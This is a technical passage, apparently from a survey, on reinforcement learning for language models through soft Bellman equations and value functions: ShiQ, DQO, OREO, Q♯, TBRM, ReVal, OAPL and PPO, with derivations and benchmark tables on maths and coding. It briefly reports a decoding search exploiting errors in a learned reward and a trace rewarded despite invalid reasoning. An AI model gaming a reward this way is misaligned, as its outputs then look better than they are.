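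In the multiplication example, suppose the reference model picks each split half the time, then succeeds 80% of the time after the correct split and 20% after the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the best policy picks the correct split 80% of the time, which is also the share of the reference model's successful traces that begin with that split. For small β, the best policy approximately matches the reference model's distribution over successful traces. It still picks the wrong split 20% of the time but then almost always corrects it, so its success rate is above 99.99%. With β = 1, it picks the correct split 64% of the time and succeeds 73% of the time.

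Soft values depend only on the reference model, so they stay fixed during training, unlike the values PPO estimates, which change whenever the policy does.

The smooth average is also less sensitive to noise than a maximum. If the estimates for the next tokens have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, one backup inflates the soft value by at most σ²/(2β) on average. For σ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0005, compared with an average inflation of 0.025 for a hard maximum over 100 tied tokens. But over 23,000 one-step backups, the excess could still reach 11.5, so a KL penalty alone doesn't make bootstrapping safe on long traces.

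### What happens with a hard maximum

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained logits as Q-values with the ordinary maximum and no KL penalty. The model was a one-layer transformer that had to write a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. When it received a reward only for a valid complete path, its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on the training problems. The paper proves that if training converges, every next node other than the target ends up with the same logit, so the logits no longer distinguish nodes that lead to the target from nodes that don't.

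Rewarding individual steps solved the problem. The model received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each move between unconnected nodes. With these rewards, Q-learning found valid paths for new pairs of nodes more often than a policy gradient did. It also kept several correct paths for each pair, whereas the policy gradient without a KL penalty eventually produced only one.

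The proof assumes that the logits depend only on the current node and the target, so it does not directly apply to a model that reads its whole trace. But the experiment produced the kind of tie that the definition of Q* predicts for text with a single terminal reward.

### Every language model is a Q-function for some reward

The soft policy formula has the same form as a softmax. A model reproduces the best policy exactly if its logits are

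ℓ(s, a) = Q(s, a)/β + ln π_ref(a | s).

Rafailov and colleagues count the term β ln π_ref as part of Q, which makes their Q-values β times the logits. They prove that, under mild assumptions, reward functions for text and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one. Any language model is therefore the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

This result is limited because the reward may have nothing to do with correct answers. Also, adding a constant, such as 5, to all the logits at a prefix leaves every probability unchanged but changes the Q-values and the implied reward. Training determines whether the Q-values track the chance of success.

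Rafailov and colleagues used the result to reinterpret DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. DPO compares whole responses, but the trained model gives each token an implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref). At the optimum, this reward equals the token's soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and the advantages in a trace add up to R minus the soft value of the prompt.

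To see whether DPO learns to assign credit, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed for the altered words but hardly changed for the others. However, this evidence comes from only a few short summaries, and the researchers call for larger studies.

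The identity also means that searching for the response with the highest total implicit reward is the same as searching for the most probable response under the trained model. A search that kept five candidate summaries at a time raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

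### Building ShiQ's loss in four steps

Clavier and colleagues designed ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") to train logits directly as soft Q-values, without a critic or a separate copy of the network to compute targets. They started from a naive loss and fixed its problems one at a time. Each version of the loss has the same best policy, provided the data cover every trace the reference model could generate.

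The naive loss treats the logits q as soft Q-values and penalises the squared violation of the soft Bellman equation:

[r + β ln Σ π_ref(a′ | s′) · exp(q(s′, a′)/β) − q(s, a)]².

Minimising it would give the right Q-values, but these are not the logits of the best policy. Generating text would therefore require running both the trained model and the reference model and combining their outputs at every token.

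The second version removes that requirement by building the reference model's probabilities into the logits, as in the identity above. Write v(s) for the logarithm of the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens, which is the quantity softmax uses to normalise the probabilities. The equation becomes

β · ℓ(s, a) = r + β ln π_ref(a | s) + β · v(s′).

A program can now sample from the trained model in the usual way. But the reference model's logits, the natural starting point, don't satisfy this equation even when every reward is zero. The left side then exceeds the right by β[v_ref(s) − v_ref(s′)], and pretraining doesn't keep v_ref constant from one prefix to the next, because the softmax output doesn't depend on it. If v_ref jumps from 12 to 15 and β is 0.1, the squared error is 0.09. A thousand such jumps add 90 to the loss, so the early training updates would correct numbers that have no effect on the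 text.

The third version measures everything relative to the reference model:

β[ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)] = r + β[v(s′) − v_ref(s′)].

Without a reward, the reference logits satisfy the equation exactly, so training doesn't change the model. Clavier and colleagues justify this shift with potential-based reward shaping, a standard result from 1999. It shows that adding any function of the next state to the reward and subtracting the same function of the current state doesn't change which policy is best.

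This version still passes the reward back only one token per pass. The final version avoids that delay by adding up the equations from token t to the end of the trace. Most of the v terms cancel, which leaves

β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] = R − β · Σ ln[π(a_k | s_k) / π_ref(a_k | s_k)],

where the sum runs from k = t to T. ShiQ's loss is the squared difference between the two sides, added up over every t. Each square contains R, so the reward reaches all the tokens in the first update.

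The left side is the soft value of the prefix. ShiQ stores this value, which other methods would get from a critic, in the otherwise unused constant in the logits. This is awkward because the constant must equal V/β, which could reach 1,000 with a reward of 1 and β = 0.001.

Unlike ordinary n-step returns, this equation holds for traces from any policy. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model solves a problem half the time, which gives the prompt a soft value of 0.931. The best policy makes each successful trace about twice as likely, so the β ln terms sum to 0.069, and subtracting that from the reward of 1 gives 0.931. It makes each failed trace about 11,000 times less likely, so the terms sum to −0.931, and subtracting that from the reward of 0 also gives 0.931. Because the change in probability exactly offsets the difference in reward, old attempts, worked solutions and fresh traces can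 all go into the same training set.

The equation also shows that a failed trace has no effect at the start of training, when the model matches the reference model and the error at every token is R. Once successful traces have raised the stored values of similar prefixes, a failed trace gets a lower reward than predicted, and training makes its tokens less likely. The last tokens can get much larger updates than the first ones because the log-probability of token k appears in k of the squared errors.

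### ShiQ's own tests

The first test was a bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice. The three options had rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and the data consisted mostly of the worst one. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that chooses at random, the best policy picks the three options about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. ShiQ converged to this policy slightly faster than CoPG, a method that compares the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO converged to a different policy, but it received only rankings, and these were not generated according to the preference model it assumes.

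The second test used a 5 by 5 grid. In one version, the agent received a reward of 7 at the far corner and nothing elsewhere, and ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach the corner. In the other, the agent received 4 at a square along the way and 3 at the corner, and only ShiQ consistently learned to collect both. ShiQ's advantage appeared when there was an intermediate reward, which final-answer training doesn't provide.

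Clavier and colleagues then trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, on two public collections of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a separate model to score the replies. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards, although ShiQ did not need pairs of replies to the same prompt. DPO and DRO, another offline method, improved the reward less. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of instructions, ShiQ again matched CoPG, while DPO got similar rewards but moved the model much further from the reference model.

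The researchers also tested ShiQ with parts removed. Without the shift, the model started with a higher loss and ended with lower rewards. The one-step version passed the reward back to earlier tokens poorly. But on the tasks tested, a version with only one equation per reply, starting from the prompt, performed as well as the full method, which has an equation for every token.

The last test used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call software functions correctly over several turns of conversation, with a reward after each turn. ShiQ outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, but the experiment used only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing. The version of ShiQ with fewer equations again did as well as the full one.

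None of these experiments tested long mathematical reasoning. They also used only stored data, so they don't show how ShiQ would perform on fresh traces from a model that is still improving.

### Offline methods on maths problems

Earlier methods based on the soft Bellman equation did train on maths. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DQO, which calculates Q-values from the language model's probabilities and gets state values from a separate critic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method, OREO. Both methods learn from stored correct and incorrect solutions, which need not come in pairs.

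The main results, in per cent, compare each method with the best of the other offline methods in the same study:

| Method and model | Test | Starting model | Best rival | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| | MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| DQO, Gemma 7B | GSM8K | 39.7 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| | MATH | 17.0 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
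| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 73.5 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| | MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| | MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 49.2 |

Simpler methods also achieved most of DQO's improvement over the starting model. For Qwen2.5-Math and in all the OREO results, the best alternative was rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate only its correct solutions. DQO and OREO beat the best alternatives by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Neither study compared its method with GRPO or PPO on newly generated traces, so the results show that values help a model learn from a fixed set of solutions, but not whether they improve on current training methods.

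The Qwen model in the DQO study was first trained on 4,096 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, so it wrote longer traces than the Gemma model did. Its traces were still limited to 4,096 tokens, less than a fifth of the average number DeepSeek-R1 used on AIME 2025.

Ji and colleagues also tested how much DQO should rely on its own estimates. The parameter λ blends returns over different numbers of steps. At λ = 1, the target is the actual result of the trace minus the KL penalty, with no bootstrapping. At λ = 0.95, the critic's estimates outweigh the actual result within about 20 tokens. With Gemma, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH, and lower values did worse still. OREO and ShiQ also use the complete result as the target. These methods are derived from the Bellman equation, but they work best, or only work well, without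 the step-by-step backups of ordinary Q-learning.

OREO provides the strongest evidence in this group for token-level credit. Its standard version, with one equation per token, was more accurate on maths than a version with one equation per solution. A version with one equation per reasoning step did about as well as the token version, and slightly better on GSM8K. In ShiQ, the token-level and whole-response versions performed equally well. The tasks may explain the difference, since a single wrong step can ruin a maths solution, while the quality of a chat reply depends on many words. The two methods also store their values differently, so the tasks may not be the only cause.

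The OREO paper also gives reason to doubt that logits are a good place to store values. In one example, OREO's critic lowered its predicted value from 0.816 to 0.385 after the incorrect step "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The change implied by the language model's own probabilities was much smaller, although the two should agree if the soft Bellman equation holds exactly. On a harder problem, the critic favoured the correct next step, but the model's probabilities did not. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that this happens because the language model computes scores for all possible next tokens from the same internal representation of the prefix, whereas the critic's input includes the new step.

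On a word problem about baseball cards, DQO's critic likewise lowered its estimate from 0.67 to 0.10 after the model wrote a wrong equation, and then to almost zero. But the estimate later rose to 0.47 when the model wrongly concluded that the question contradicted itself. The example came from the training set, so it is weak evidence of how well the critic would judge a new problem.

A critic can also help choose between solutions. In a search that kept seven partial solutions and extended each in seven ways, OREO's critic selected the best seven after every step. This improved accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and a relative 17.9% on MATH500, compared with taking the most likely token each time.

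*VerifierQ* (2024) uses Q-learning only for this kind of judging. It trains a verifier, a separate model that scores solutions, and leaves the model that writes them unchanged. The method keeps Q-values within fixed bounds, uses the same lopsided regression as ILQL to avoid taking a maximum over all tokens, and adds a conservative term to counter overestimates. According to the paper, the verifier was more accurate, efficient and robust on maths problems than one trained by supervised learning.

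### Guiding a fixed model with a small one

Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp") applies the formula for soft values almost directly. Since the soft value depends only on the reference model's chance of success, a network can learn that chance as an ordinary yes-or-no prediction. For each candidate token, the program multiplies the reference model's probability by

1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1),

where p is the predicted chance of success after that token, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The large model's weights never change. The same small network also works with any β, so a developer can adjust the strength of the guidance after training.

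The training data consists of solutions that the guided model starts and the unguided reference model finishes. Because the reference model finishes them, the final result is a correct training label for its chance of success. The guided model writes the first part because guidance leads to prefixes that the reference model would rarely write by itself, and a network trained only on the reference model's traces might be inaccurate on them.

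Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama network to guide larger Llama models. They compared Q♯ with CD (controlled decoding), which multiplies each probability by exp(p/β) instead. The first three columns of results are accuracies in per cent, and the last two show how far each method moved from the reference model:

| Guided model and test | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | KL with CD | KL with Q♯ |
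|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, both methods prefer the same tokens, but CD changes the probabilities too much. If two tokens lead to success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, Q♯ raises the odds of the better one ninefold, while CD raises them about 3,000-fold. Prediction errors also have a larger effect under CD. This explains why CD moves much further from the reference model without gaining accuracy.

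The two methods can also disagree about which token is better when rewards take other values. In an example from the paper, a safe branch always earns 0.1, while on a risky branch the reference model earns a reward of 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise. CD ranks the safe branch higher because its average reward is higher. With β = 0.1, Q♯ ranks the risky branch higher because its soft value is 0.70, reflecting that the best policy would repeat the rare success. With β = 1, that soft value falls to 0.08, so Q♯ also ranks the safe branch higher.

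The small network could also guide a much larger model. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. With the older Llama 3 70B, single answers improved in accuracy by about one percentage point, but the most common of eight answers did not.

Q♯ did much better on a path-finding task. The model sees a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node, and has to write the path to a given goal. Next-token pretraining teaches it to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to the end, so with five paths it succeeds a fifth of the time. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and a variant of DPO both failed to correct this. Q♯ and CD both brought accuracy close to 100%, because a network that predicts success from the first step can redirect the model before it follows the wrong path.

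Q♯ has to run a small network alongside the large model during generation, which ShiQ was designed to avoid. Q♯ learns the chance of success at each prefix from the final results of complete traces, without passing values from one prefix to the next. It uses the Bellman equation only to prove that this is enough.

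## One Bellman equation for the whole trace: TBRM

In ShiQ's tests, using one equation per reply, starting from the prompt, worked as well as using one per token. Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, uses only one equation per reply and applies it to fresh traces on maths problems. It needs no critic or clipping, and it can learn from one attempt at each problem, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts.

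### Adding up the residuals

A residual is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Ordinary Q-learning holds one side fixed as a target and moves the other towards it. Residual minimization, an idea from the 1980s, adjusts both sides at once to minimize the squared gap. It suits tasks such as text generation, where an action always has the same result.

TBRM treats the logits ℓ as soft Q-values with the reference model's probabilities built in, as ShiQ's second version does. Dividing that equation by β gives the residual for token t:

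δ_t = ℓ(s_t, a_t) − ln π_ref(a_t | s_t) − r_t/β − v(s_(t+1)).

As before, v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens, and it is zero after the last token. A logit equals v(s) plus the logarithm of the token's probability, so the residual is also

δ_t = v(s_t) − v(s_(t+1)) + ln[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] − r_t/β.

In the sum of these residuals along a trace, every v except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

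δ = v(s_1) + Σ ln[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] − R/β.

TBRM's loss is δ², averaged over traces. Computing it requires only the final reward, the tokens' probabilities under the two models, and one number from the prompt.

Take the correct four-token solution of 17 × 24, with β = 0.1, so that the reward of 1 counts as 10. Suppose that training is partly complete and the model's numbers are as follows:

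| Token | v before | v after | ln(π/π_ref) | r/β | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 340 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 68 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 408 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.8 |

The residuals add up to −1.4. The short formula gives the same result, 8.0 + 0.6 − 10, and the loss is 1.96. If the value stored after "340" were 20 instead of 9.5, the residual for "340" would fall by 10.5 and the one for "68" would rise by the same amount. The sum would not change, so the loss does not constrain the values stored in the middle of a trace.

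The loss still determines the best policy. If it is zero on every trace the reference model could write, then

π(trace) = π_ref(trace) · exp[R/β − v(s_1)].

The probabilities of all traces add up to 1, so v(s_1) must equal the prompt's soft value divided by β. The formula then gives exactly the best policy under the KL penalty, and the probabilities of whole traces determine each token's probability.

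### One weight for every token

The gradient of the loss for one trace is

2δ · [∇v(s_1) + ∇ ln π(a_1 | s_1) + … + ∇ ln π(a_T | s_T)].

The same factor, 2δ, multiplies every token's term. Training moves against the gradient, so in the example it raises the log-probability of all four tokens, each with a weight of 2.8. Although TBRM comes from a Bellman equation, it assigns credit within a single trace as evenly as GRPO does. As with GRPO, it takes many traces to distinguish better tokens from worse ones.

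A sample solution from Yuan and colleagues shows how spreading credit evenly across a trace can reinforce errors. In an AIME problem, Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists all the finite sets whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of A. The trained 7B model miscounted the sets with a given largest element, changed an exponent by mistake, and then solved the problem as if it had made neither error, reaching the correct answer of 55. In training, a trace like this would earn the full reward, and TBRM would reinforce the false formula as strongly as the valid steps.

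TBRM is closely related to a policy gradient. Multiplying −δ by β gives

R − β · Σ ln[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] − β · v(s_1),

which is the reward, minus the KL charge, minus a prediction made from the prompt. On fresh traces, the update is therefore a policy gradient with a learned baseline, plus a term that trains the baseline. The baseline does the job of GRPO's group average, which is why one trace per problem can be enough.

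A policy gradient has to reweight traces that the current model didn't generate, while TBRM, like ShiQ, can use them without reweighting. But Yuan and colleagues used each batch of fresh traces for one update and then discarded it, so their main experiments don't test this advantage.

Clavier and colleagues designed ShiQ to learn token by token, with a separate squared residual for every suffix of the trace, so later tokens count more often. In the example, if the reference model's v is zero throughout, the four suffixes have residuals of −1.4, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.8. The tokens then receive these weights:

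| Token | TBRM | ShiQ |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 340 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 68 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 408 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

Most of the variation in ShiQ's column comes from position, but the stored values matter too. If v after the split were 12 instead of 9, the second suffix's residual would be +2.3 and the weight for "340" would be −1.8. ShiQ would make "340" less likely even though the trace succeeded, because the result fell short of what the model had predicted after the split. This can be useful if the stored values are accurate and harmful if they are not.

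### What the guarantee covers

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can find a nearly optimal policy from another policy's traces. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they show that with high probability

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ √[T · C · (β²ε + T² · d/N)].

J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, N is the number of traces, d is the number of parameters, and ε is the gap between the loss where training stopped and the lowest possible loss. C measures how well the data cover what other policies would do. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the exact soft Q-values, that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and that the traces are independent samples from one fixed policy.

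If training reaches the lowest loss, the bound is proportional to T^(3/2). For 7 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, it drops below 1 only with more than 10^19 traces. The bound is therefore useful for showing that the error grows polynomially in T for a given C.

That was not obvious, because the loss is small on the old policy's traces, but the new policy's performance depends on the residuals along its own traces. The standard way to relate the two is to reweight each trace by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, but this ratio is a product of T factors and can grow exponentially with length.

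The proof replaces the product with a sum. At each state, it uses the expected total of the remaining residuals if the old policy continues. The total for a trace then equals this expectation at the first state plus the change each token makes to the expected total for the whole trace. Each change averages zero given everything before it, so the changes are uncorrelated, and the average square of the total is the sum of the average squares of its parts. If the total is usually small, every change must usually be small too. The proof can then reweight each change separately, using only how often the two policies take that action in that state. Jia and colleagues had proved a similar result for outcome rewards, and the new version is simpler and tighter by a factor of T².

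For text, however, C again comes close to a ratio between the probabilities of whole traces, so it can itself grow exponentially with length.

If the data come from the reference model and it solves a problem with probability p, the best policy makes each successful trace at most 1/p times as likely as the reference model does. For a problem with a 1% success rate, that is a factor of at most 100, however long the traces are. But the theorem uses the largest C over every policy the network could represent, so this limit on the best policy does not improve its guarantee.

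### Results on short traces

Yuan and colleagues trained two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. Training ran for 760 steps of 128 problems each, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens and β = 0.002. They sampled one trace per problem for PPO, four for GRPO, and tried both settings for TBRM. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average over six tests: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

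| Method | Traces per problem | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, average | 7B, AIME | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of traces, TBRM's average is 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the competing method's, while every method gained at least 9 points over the starting model. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the 7B model trained with TBRM led GRPO by 1.6 points, which amounts to half a problem. With one trace, it trailed PPO by slightly less than that. PPO used its software's recommended learning rate for the policy, while TBRM used one at least twice as high. In a first version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues wrote that TBRM "consistently" outperformed PPO and GRPO,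 but in the conference abstract they write that it "matches or surpasses" them.

With one trace per problem, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and 22.5% less time per step, because it had no critic to store and train. It was also 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four traces per problem, though its average accuracy was about one point lower. When both used four traces per problem, TBRM and GRPO needed similar resources.

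The limit of 2,048 tokens is less than a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025. A single residual adds up the log-ratios of every token in the trace, so we can't tell much from these results about how noisy the method would be on traces that long.

To support adjusting both sides of the equation at once, an appendix compares TBRM with a version that keeps v(s_1) fixed at its value from the previous round. The task has two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner can choose only between two sets of logits, (0, 0) and the correct (10, 0). With β = 0.1 and the constant reference term left out, TBRM's average loss is 50 for (0, 0) and 0 for (10, 0), so it picks the correct set.

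The iterative version starts from (0, 0), where v is 0.69. It keeps v at 0.69 while the learner compares the two sets of logits, even though v should be 10 under the correct set. The loss is then 50 for the wrong logits and about 87 for the correct ones, so the learner keeps the wrong ones forever. This proves that the iterative version can get stuck, but only where no small improvement is available. A neural network can change its logits gradually, and the paper doesn't compare the two versions on a language model.

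### A better starting point, and old traces

Wang and colleagues, whose method ReVal reuses stored traces, found a flaw in how TBRM starts. If no trace earns a reward, training should leave the model unchanged, but the reference model's v(s_1) is not zero. If it is 12, for example, every residual is +12, and each update makes whatever the model has just written less likely. On fresh traces these updates average out and leave only noise, but on stored traces they may not average out.

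Wang and colleagues describe this as a change in the best policy, though strictly the best policy is still the reference model, with its logits at the prompt shifted by a constant to make v zero. Training starts from the unshifted logits, so ReVal subtracts the reference model's v(s_1) from the sum, the same shift that ShiQ uses. The residual then starts at zero when there is no reward.

They compared the methods on seven tests, with eight traces per problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's solutions, wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote about 600. The average accuracies in per cent were:

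| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

TBRM performed worse than GRPO on both models, whereas its developers had found the opposite. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they trained on different problems, with more traces per problem, so neither comparison settles whether TBRM or GRPO is better. ReVal's lead over TBRM also has several possible causes. ReVal uses each trace for about two updates on average, and for the Qwen model it included two further changes.

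The first was to reset the reference model to the current one every 200 steps. Without resets, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps because the growing log-ratios offset the reward. The second was to subtract the group's average reward, so ReVal brings back the group comparison that TBRM was designed to avoid. This worked better than giving failed traces a reward of 0, which mainly pulls the model back towards the reference and does little to discourage the error. Rewards of +1 and −1 could make the model worse.

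The right β also depends on length. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token, it adds up to 6 over 600 tokens and 50 over 5,000. With β = 0.02, the reward for a correct answer is 50 on the same scale, so the KL penalty would cancel the whole reward on the longer trace. Wang and colleagues used 0.02 for the 7B model and 0.002 for the model with longer answers. When they tried 0.002 on the 7B model, the model moved much further from the reference, which they warn can lead to collapse. A method that uses one sum per trace therefore needs β retuned as the model learns to write longer traces.

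In a run with one trace per problem, reusing traces let ReVal reach its best results in about 18% less time than GRPO, with 470 rounds of text generation instead of 580. On single problems, with up to eight updates per round, ReVal learned about four times as fast as GRPO, but that test only measures how quickly a model can master one question.

### Group baselines on the Countdown puzzle

Plain TBRM was unstable when used to train a small Qwen model on Countdown, a task where the model combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The loss swung widely without clearly declining. One remedy is to subtract the average residual of the other attempts at the same puzzle from each trace's residual, which cancels v(s_1) because it is the same for every attempt. The training loss kept a small share of the original residual, but most of the signal came from comparing attempts, as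 in GRPO.

A second addition makes use of failures. If an attempt aims for 30 and reaches 31, the program changes the target in the prompt to 31 and trains on the new puzzle as well. Pass@1 below is the chance that one answer is right, and Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen is:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TBRM | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| With group baseline, 100 steps | 0.56 | 0.78 |
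| With group baseline, 150 steps | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| With relabelled failures, 130 steps | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| With relabelled failures, 200 steps | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The group baseline raised Pass@16 from 0.74 to 0.84, but Pass@1 had dropped to 0.46 by then. At the earlier checkpoint, Pass@1 had barely changed. Relabelling raised Pass@1 to 0.64 and returned Pass@16 to its starting value. Longer training with relabelled puzzles tended to collapse. No version was best on both measures. Relabelling also relies on a feature of Countdown that most maths problems lack, since a wrong proof or calculation is seldom the right answer to a slightly different question.

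### Measuring the prompt's value by sampling

TBRM reads the prompt's value from the logits. Two related methods estimate it from samples instead, and both use old traces in their experiments.

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, define the value of a prefix as the prompt's value plus β times the log-ratios of the tokens so far. With this definition, every Bellman residual before the end of the trace is zero, whatever the parameters are. The smooth average of the next token's contribution is

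β ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = β ln Σ π(a | s) = β ln 1 = 0,

so the value of a prefix always agrees with the values one token later. Only the last value can be wrong, because it has to match the reward. The equation that remains is TBRM's, with a measured number in place of v(s_1). Cohen and colleagues obtain that number before training, from 800 attempts at each problem by the reference model.

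They trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming contest problems. In one run, half of the data came from stored correct solutions by people, a larger Llama model and earlier training runs. That run solved 6.3% of the problems with a single answer, compared with 6.0% for a run with only new traces and 8.4% for PPO. With ten answers per problem, the order was reversed. PPO soon settled on one solution for each problem, so its extra answers added little, while the new method kept producing varied ones. The new method also trained 85% faster than PPO, because the machines that generate text needed a new copy of the model only every ten batches.

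One of their experiments bears directly on credit assignment. In 50,000 traces, they searched for pivotal tokens, where the chance of success changes sharply, and measured that chance with ten continuations from each prefix they examined. Training the prefix values to match these measurements clearly improved the results, while training on the same continuations with only the final equation did not. The extra text was the same in both cases, so the gain came from training the model directly on where in the trace its chance of success changed, which it had not learned from the final equation alone.

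*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) starts from the practical problem that much supposedly on-policy training is already off-policy. The software that generates traces and the software that trains the model can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical weights. In large systems, the copy of the model that generates traces is also often several updates behind the copy being trained.

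The OAPL method uses the generating copy as the reference model. It estimates the prompt's soft value from the results of a group of traces, then minimises the same kind of squared residual for the whole trace. Every so often, the program copies the trained weights into the generating copy and discards the old traces.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on maths problems with traces of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times Yuan and colleagues' limit. OAPL updated the copy of the model that generated the traces every 50 steps. GRPO used traces at most one step old, with weights to correct for the mismatch between that copy and the model being trained. Over three runs each, OAPL was more accurate on average than GRPO on three sets of 2025 competition problems, and it kept its lead when the models could make several attempts at each problem.

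In a programming experiment with traces of up to about 32,000 tokens, OAPL trained a 14-billion-parameter model for about 400 updates before refreshing the stored traces. It matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, using about 200,000 traces, while DeepCoder used 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's traces had a lower length limit, and counting those as half reduces its total to 580,000. The comparison is still slightly biased towards OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints by their test scores.

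OAPL also departs from the theory in a way that makes it more like GRPO. The derivation has one β, but the experiments use two. In the maths runs, the β for the prompt's value was 1 or 5, while the β in the residual was 0.01 or 0.001. For a problem that the model solves half the time, a β of 1 or 5 gives a value between 0.52 and 0.62, close to the plain average of 0.5. Using 0.01 in both places would give a value of 0.99, so a correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.01. With two different βs, no policy can satisfy the equation exactly, so OAPL's success is better evidence for training on old traces than for the soft Bellman equation. Every token in a trace still shares one residual, and Ritter and colleagues suggest training value functions on old traces to assign credit better.

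## Learned critics: PPO on long reasoning traces

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the value V of every prefix. The value after a token is also that token's action value, so the critic needs one output per prefix rather than one for each of 100,000 possible tokens. PPO never takes a maximum over the tokens' action values.

### From TD errors to advantages

The critic's predictions at neighbouring prefixes give the one-step TD error, this time without squaring it:

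δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, the TD error is the change in the predicted chance of success. If the prediction falls from 0.775 to 0.10 when the model writes "58", the TD error is −0.675. At the last token, it is the terminal reward minus the last prediction.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the TD errors from token t onward and gives later ones less weight:

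A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

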